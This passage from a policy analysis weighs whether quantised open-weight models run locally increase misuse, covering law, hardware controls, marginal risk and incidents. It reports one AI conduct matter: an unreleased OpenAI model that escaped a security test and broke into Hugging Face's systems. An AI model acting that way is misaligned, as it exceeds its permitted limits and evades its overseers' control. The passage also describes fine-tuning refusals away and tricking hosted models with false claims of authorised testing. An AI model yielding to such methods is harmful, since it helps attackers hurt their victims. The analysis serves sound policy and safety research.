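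Reported cases are the third kind of evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits. Such cases become known when users publish their work, a victim complains or the police examine a computer. A fraudulent email usually doesn't show which model wrote it, or at what precision the model ran. Hosting providers can search their logs for abuse and announce what they find, so public reports probably overrepresent hosted models.

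### Optional filters and platform takedowns

A user can add back some of the missing safeguards. Several developers publish small filter models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which can check requests and replies on the user's machine.

Running a filter alongside the chat model takes memory and time. If a 12 GB card holds a four-bit chat model with 8 billion weights and a filter of the same size, only 3 GB is left for the attention cache and everything else. A filter with one billion weights needs only about 0.6 GB but will probably make more mistakes. Users will probably quantise the filter too, so the quantised version needs its own test.

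A filter is useful when whoever controls the machine wants it, such as a school, employer or parent. It also protects a business whose customers talk to a local model but can't change the software. It doesn't stop an owner who wants harmful answers. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing such filters with open-weight models but say users can trivially disable them.

Platforms have more power because most people get their files from a few large libraries. A platform can remove a model, refuse new uploads or make users accept conditions before they download. But a condition on downloading the original doesn't necessarily apply to copies. Meta requires users to accept a licence before they download Llama 3.2 1B from Hugging Face, yet anyone can download builds of the same model from Ollama's library with one command.

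Removing an uploaded file has similar limits. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that compressed copies of models without safeguards stay available from other accounts and libraries after the original upload is removed. A takedown can still make a model harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't affect files that people have already saved.

Cloud and hosting companies could do more about exposed servers by warning their customers or changing the default settings. Xu and colleagues attribute 47% of their observations to ten such providers. For a server in someone's home, there is often nobody comparable to contact. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 19% of the servers it found.

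### Who is answerable for a four-bit copy

In the European Union, responsibility for a model normally stays with its original developer and doesn't pass to someone who quantises it. The AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. A volunteer who publishes a quantised build under their own account might seem to fit this definition.

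The European Commission addressed modified models in guidelines of July 2025, which are not legally binding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. The guidelines suggest treating a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

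Rounding a model's weights takes far less computation than this threshold. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is about 2.4 × 10²³. Round-to-nearest needs no training. GPTQ runs about 260,000 tokens of calibration text through the model at about two operations per weight per token, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ in total. Even if its corrections doubled that figure, the total would be less than a ten-millionth of the threshold.

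Quantising a model also doesn't change its class under the EU AI Act, because the thresholds are based on the computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines treat more than 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Llama 3.1 8B falls between the two thresholds, and so does its four-bit copy, which has the same training history.

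Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computation that the compute test misses it, which Gomes calls a regulatory blind spot. Chen and colleagues undid most of a model's safety training with ten examples. Someone who did the same and published the result would fall as far below the threshold as a volunteer who had only rounded the weights.

Under the AI Act, a company that builds a four-bit copy into a product has its own duties as the provider of an AI system. These depend on the system's use, so software that ranks job applicants has to meet stricter rules than a writing aid. Gomes also points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which will usually exempt a volunteer's upload but not a company's product. Courts have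 yet to decide whether rounding a model counts as a substantial modification under the directive.

Someone who runs a copy of the model at home for personal purposes has no duties as a user under the AI Act. Criminal law still applies, so a person who commits fraud with a local model is as guilty as one who uses a hosted service. Such users can be punished if the police find them, but the law gives nobody a way to detect them.

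Other countries have fewer specific rules. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework that specifically governed open-weight models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered both open and closed models and focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

A more recent Chinese proposal, the framework by Tse and colleagues, comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. Under the framework, developers should set stricter limits for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, because they can't add safeguards afterwards. The EU's voluntary code of practice is similar. According to Özcan and colleagues, it concentrates on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is so difficult. Both approaches leave the decision with the original model's developer, who may never see the builds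 that people use.

### Controls built into chips

If software controls are too easy to remove, governments could try to put controls into the hardware. Gomes reviews several proposals, including FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Many rely on attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key that its owner can't read to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The chip sends the result to an outside party, which checks the signature. A chip could slow itself down when running unapproved software. Other proposals would have chips log training runs or confirm which country they are in, to enforce export rules.

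These ideas suit data centres better than homes. A speed limit would be hard to set on a gaming card, because chatting uses so little of its arithmetic capacity. Generating 100 tokens per second with a model of 27 billion weights takes about 5 trillion operations per second, roughly 5% of what an RTX 5090 can do for a game. A limit low enough to block chatting would therefore make the card useless for games. The chip would have to distinguish chat models from games, and people could still use older cards or run smaller models on the main processor.

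Approving individual models would be no easier. Different publishers' builds of the same model almost never match exactly, so a list of approved fingerprints would need an entry for every build and every update. If the chip blocked unlisted files, nobody could quantise a model at home without permission, but if it allowed them, a user could get around the list by changing a single weight.

The civil-liberties objection is that such a chip would have to inspect what people run on their own computers and report it, or at least refuse to run some of it. Whoever controlled the list could later add other software, such as encryption or anti-censorship tools. Gomes favours hardware controls but accepts that any such system has to address the problems of civil liberties, older hardware and large-scale attestation. For home computers, the objection seems decisive for now, since people would certainly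 lose privacy for a doubtful gain in safety.

Gomes argues for hardware controls partly out of concern that if governments restrict open-weight models and offer nothing in their place, demand may move to informal channels and foreign providers, where regulators see even less. Gomes cites the smuggling of restricted chips as evidence that controls displace some activity. Chips are only an analogy for model weights, but weights are much easier to smuggle.

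### What private use is worth

When no provider keeps records, a patient can ask about a diagnosis, or a journalist can search leaked documents, without leaving a copy on a company's servers that an employee could read, a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Some organisations are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. Tse and colleagues list such cases among the benefits of open weights, along with use in places without reliable internet. Monitoring that could detect fraud would also expose the patient's and the journalist's requests.

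Local users also don't depend on a provider's decisions. A developer can't recall a faulty model from users' machines, but for the same reason, a clinic that has spent months testing a model can keep using it. This independence matters more in countries with little computing infrastructure of their own. Gomes cites a study which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips needed for AI.

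Outside research also depends on access to weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Much of the evidence on quantisation would not exist without such access. For example, Kaya could not have run the experiments with altered rounding errors on a hosted service. Security teams can also inspect and adapt open-weight models on their own systems without telling an outside company which weaknesses they are investigating.

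A hospital or university can still control an open-weight model by running it on its own server, keeping logs and deciding who may use it. Patients' data then stays in the building, and the institution can catch staff who misuse the model.

Running a model locally protects privacy only if the owner sets it up properly. On an exposed Ollama server, strangers can use the model at the owner's expense and can even delete it. The danger is greater when the model can call tools that access files or run programs. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the exposed servers advertised this ability. If one of these models is connected to private documents, a stranger may be able to ask it what the documents contain.

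## Whether cheap local running increases misuse

The argument that four-bit models at home increase misuse has five premises:

1. Models able to help with serious harm run on hardware that individuals own.
2. Safeguards inside the weights do not bind anyone who holds the weights.
3. Nobody observes what a local user does with the model.
4. Some people therefore get harmful help that they could not get otherwise.
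5. Four-bit storage made this possible, and open release alone would not have.

The conclusion is that storing models in four bits and running them locally increases misuse. Without the premise about four-bit storage, the argument would be about publishing weights at any precision. The conclusion is also weak, since a single extra fraud would make it true. It is harder to determine how much harm local running adds, and of what kind.

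### What individuals can run

Harmful tasks vary greatly in difficulty. A convincing scam email requires little more than fluent prose, which a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters can write on an ordinary gaming graphics card. 10a Labs studied models with deliberately removed safeguards and found that 41% of the uploads had 3 to 8 billion parameters, the range that suits home computers best.

Breaking into computer networks takes far more ability, and the evidence for it comes from much larger models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares older closed models with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines,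 which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The network had no defenders, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 before it stalled. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government testing centre CAISI, also rates the model's hacking ability as level with that of Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 is far too big for a gaming card. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives its size as 750 billion parameters, so at 4.5 bits per parameter its weights take up about 420 GB and need fourteen RTX 5090 cards. CAISI ran an eight-bit version on cloud servers with data-centre chips. Models that fit on one card trail the best models by about a year, so the strongest evidence of dangerous ability concerns models that hardly anyone runs at home. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls in between. It takes up less than 70 GB and just fits on a computer with a 12 GB card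 and 64 GB of main memory.

### Copies with refusals removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, or edit the weights to the same effect. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its own gpt-oss-120b in this way before release. The further training brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to 0%, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA.

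Most users don't need to do this themselves, because other people publish altered models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them. It also cites two counts from 2025, 8,608 models by Sokhansanj and 11,000 by Zilong Lin and colleagues. Producers uploaded about 89 new altered models a month until a tool that automates the process caught on in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reports that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone have appeared.

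These figures show how easy such models are to find, but not how many people use them. 10a Labs counted uploads rather than distinct sets of weights, and used a language model to sort them, with no human check. Alteration also doesn't always remove refusals completely, as Sokhansanj's altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Quantising a model to 4 bits contributes very little to misuse, because the quantised model usually still refuses most of the requests that the original refuses. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can download one instead of hoping that quantisation has damaged the safety training.

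Developers could in principle build safeguards that survive such changes. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four open-weight models by running the harmful training for longer. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than at release, although one defence kept the harm low on one model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways to delete the dangerous skill, using harmless skills as stand-ins. No method met all three of these conditions: it could be applied after an evaluation had flagged the skill, it resisted retraining, and it left other abilities intact.

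The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that filtering the training data is more promising, at least for biology. But OpenAI's filtering had no obvious effect. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the full datasets. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how the developer does it.

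A hosted model's safeguards can also fail. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Unlike the developer of a model that runs locally, OpenAI could then close the account and screen later training requests.

### Who could notice

Providers can use logs from their hosted models to track misuse. Anthropic found that, among the people it caught using its hosted models for cyberattacks, the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. Nobody could produce such a figure for models run locally, because providers have no logs of their use.

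Outsiders do sometimes learn of local use, because victims notice attacks and attackers make mistakes. Several of the groups whose methods investigators have described in detail had left their servers open to the internet, so more careful attackers are probably missing from the record.

Someone can get the same secrecy without a home computer by running a 16-bit model on a rented server. The rental company has a record of who paid, but it doesn't usually monitor the customer's own software or log the conversations.

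### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds to what people could do without it:

marginal harm = harm with the model available − harm with only the alternatives

How much local running adds to misuse depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a fraud, and a model at home could help all of them. Without one, 700 would get help from hosted models, another 250 would rent a server and run an open-weight model there, and the last 50 would get no model's help. If search engines are the only alternative, home models give new help to all 1,000 people. That number falls to 300 if hosted models are also available, and to 50 if people can rent servers too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that researchers find it hard to agree on a shared baseline, which makes such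 comparisons easy to misread.

Counting the people who misuse models also leaves out how long each of them can continue. A fraudster whose hosted account would have lasted a week may work for a year with a local model, which adds harm even though the fraudster already had access.

People who want to misuse a chat model have substantial alternatives to running one locally. 10a Labs describes a company that sells hosted access to models without refusals for $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words). Criminals also use mainstream models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one criminal toolkit was advertised as purpose-built but ran on public models such as Gemini.

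### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure marginal risk directly. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could and compared the result with other models, because testing the released model would have shown mainly how often it refuses. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

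The biology version of the model was trained to comply with requests, use a web browser and solve relevant problems, including finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at correcting protocols.

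For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up early. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing.

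OpenAI concluded that releasing its open model would add little to the risk from existing open models. It was judging its own product, but it probably overstated the added risk by not giving the rival open models the same harmful training. It may have understated the added risk in biology, where it compared the open model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. If o3's safeguards usually work, the public has less help available than that comparison assumes, and the open model adds more.

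Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open model scores three points above the last, each release looks like a small increase, but ten releases add 30 points.

Other developers have since run similar tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines trained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models give. This baseline has the same weakness, because it rises with every release. Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

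Government testers have not repeated OpenAI's experiment on the stronger models of 2026. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals left in place. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, since CAISI's exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose.

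### Incidents and demonstrations

*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes the clearest recorded case of a criminal using locally run models. One person in Taiwan built a system of twelve AI agents and used it to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical and personal data. Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. The operator then turned to local models that had been modified to remove their refusals. These were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes.

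In this case, the operator turned to local models because hosted ones refused, which supports the premise that local models provide otherwise unavailable help. But the operator might have got further with hosted models by lying more convincingly. Several had replied with requests for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis doesn't know how they would have responded to a forged authorisation.

Other attackers did lie to get a model's help. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on attacks between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used Anthropic's hosted Claude models, along with DeepSeek's open-weight ones, and often got them to comply by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care. The attackers may not have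 run DeepSeek's models on their own hardware, because many companies host them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports a criminal exploit of a previously unknown software flaw, the first such exploit that it believes was developed with AI. This is evidence that AI helps attackers, but not that running models locally helps them.

The strongest evidence of abuse at scale comes from image generation. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open release and local use clearly matter here, but 4-bit quantisation matters much less, because popular image generators were small enough to run on gaming cards without it. These cases also don't show how much chat models add to other kinds of abuse.

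10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These applications are weaker evidence of misuse than an attack with victims, because nobody has linked most of them to a crime and some may never have worked.

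The timing suggests that convenience matters. New applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models and coincided with the growth of Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention. 10a Labs conclude that compression and repackaging turn a published model into one that people can deploy. But Ollama offers both small files and easy installation, so these figures can't separate the effect of rounding from that of easy installation.

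### If nobody could round the weights

We can isolate the effect of four-bit storage by supposing that developers still publish the same weights but nobody can store them in fewer than 16 bits. The table shows the largest model that would fit on a gaming card with 4 GB left free for the cache and other needs.

| Card | Weights in 16 bits | Weights in 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | 4 billion | 14 billion |
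| 24 GB | 10 billion | 36 billion |
| 32 GB | 14 billion | 50 billion |

Without 4-bit quantisation, home users could no longer run the better models at full speed, but they could still run smaller ones, or run larger ones slowly from main memory. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 54 GB at 16 bits, so a desktop that reads 90 GB per second could generate at most 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, a 300-token message would take about three minutes, which is too slow for conversation but would allow about 160 scam emails in an eight-hour night.

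Running at 16 bits would affect a mixture-of-experts model less. Qwen4-35B-A3B would read about 7.6 GB per token at that precision, so the same desktop could generate up to 12 tokens per second. Its main weights would need 70 GB of memory, which some desktops have, and its lookup table could stay on the drive.

People with money would rent a server or pay a host, so losing access to 4-bit files would make little difference to an organised criminal group. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder its tests. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5.

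The people who would lose most have one gaming graphics card, want a fairly strong model, and can't or won't pay a hosting company. Some are criminals who don't want to leave a payment record. Others are students, journalists and clinics with confidential files. Nobody has measured how many belong to each group.

If developers published no weights, nobody could legally run these models at home at any precision, even if anyone could round weights. Local misuse therefore requires publication, while rounding makes such misuse cheaper and faster and extends it to larger models.

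Quantisation matters most for models that fit on home hardware at about four bits per weight but not at 16. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Its weights would take up 640 GB at 16 bits, but an ordinary desktop can hold only 256 GB of main memory. At 4.5 bits they take up 180 GB and fit. Four-bit storage could therefore determine whether a lone attacker can run a strong hacking model on a private machine.

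Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models still need substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Developments in hardware and software have weakened this argument in 2026. Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a very large model, with a single gaming card, although the rest of the machine was server hardware. Altering a model of that size is harder than running it, but Tse and colleagues point out that one person can alter it and share the result with everyone else.

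Speed still limits what people can do locally. At the speeds Axel Labs reached, reading 100 million tokens would take almost two days, and writing that many would take 27 days. A hosting company can spread this work over many machines, but someone at home has to wait. The operator in Taiwan faced a similar limit when it ran short of computing power.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release see published weights as a public good, like published research. Thinking Machines argue that people know best what AI should do in their own jobs, and should be able to shape the model directly. Every model carries its makers' assumptions, and open weights let others inspect and change them. If only a few companies control strong models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and judgement of who deserves access.

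Supporters of open models also argue that openness helps defenders. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how its staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hosted models may refuse to help honest defenders, even though attackers can get help by stealing accounts or lying to the model.

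On this view, restrictions mostly burden the people who obey them. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff used prohibited AI tools. This is consistent with Gomes's warning that bans can lead people to hide their use.

### The case for restriction

Those who favour restriction point out that a developer can publish a closed model later but can never withdraw an open one. Wrongly holding a model back deprives the public of some months of benefit, whereas the harm from a reckless release may continue for as long as the files exist. They conclude that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, and Özcan and colleagues argue that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned that waiting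 for clear evidence could be a serious mistake.

Supporters of restriction also doubt that equal access helps attackers and defenders equally. Zhang notes that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything and can't fully trust AI tools in critical systems. Hospitals and small companies are also slow to install security updates. Keeping the strongest models closed for a time lets defenders use them first. According to AISI's figures, that head start is four to seven months for hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

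Thinking Machines favours openness but proposes widening access to a model in stages: first to vetted defenders, then to the public under monitoring, and finally through open weights. Developers could then learn how people misuse the model while they can still correct it.

### Fraud, cyberattack and biology

The premise about safeguards is the best supported, and the one about four-bit storage is the least supported. Support for the others depends on the kind of harm.

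| Premise | Fraud and abuse | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models run at home | Well supported | Partly supported | Contested |
| Safeguards in the weights don't bind | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported for refusals, contested for filtered knowledge |
| Nobody observes the use | Mostly true | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| Local models add help | Contested | Some evidence | Unproven |
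| Four-bit storage was necessary | Mostly false | True for some larger models | Doubtful |

For fraud, the main advantage of a local model is that no provider can cut off access to it. Hosted models will write most of what a fraudster needs, since each message looks harmless on its own. A local model running at 200 tokens per second could write more than 50,000 short messages a day, so finding victims and moving money probably limit fraud more than writing does. An eight-billion-weight model can do this at 16 bits on a 24 GB card, without quantisation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented but that systematic data on their frequency remain limited, so nobody can say how much local models have added to them.

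The argument that cheap local running increases misuse is most convincing for cyberattacks. Hosted models refuse some of this work, which led the operator in Taiwan to turn to local models. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and four-bit storage lets some strong models run on a single desktop. However, the recorded attacks relied largely on hosted models, and the local ones performed poorly. Local running has probably increased this kind of misuse a little so far, and the effect is likely to grow as stronger models fit on cheaper machines.

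In biology, the worst outcome is far more serious, but the evidence is weaker. The gpt-oss tests measured answers to questions, not whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work. Much of the improvement came from web browsing, so a model without internet access would help less. A group able to attempt such an attack could probably afford to rent a server, so quantisation is a minor factor. Filtering the training data is also most useful in biology, because some of the dangerous knowledge comes from specific documents that a developer can leave out.
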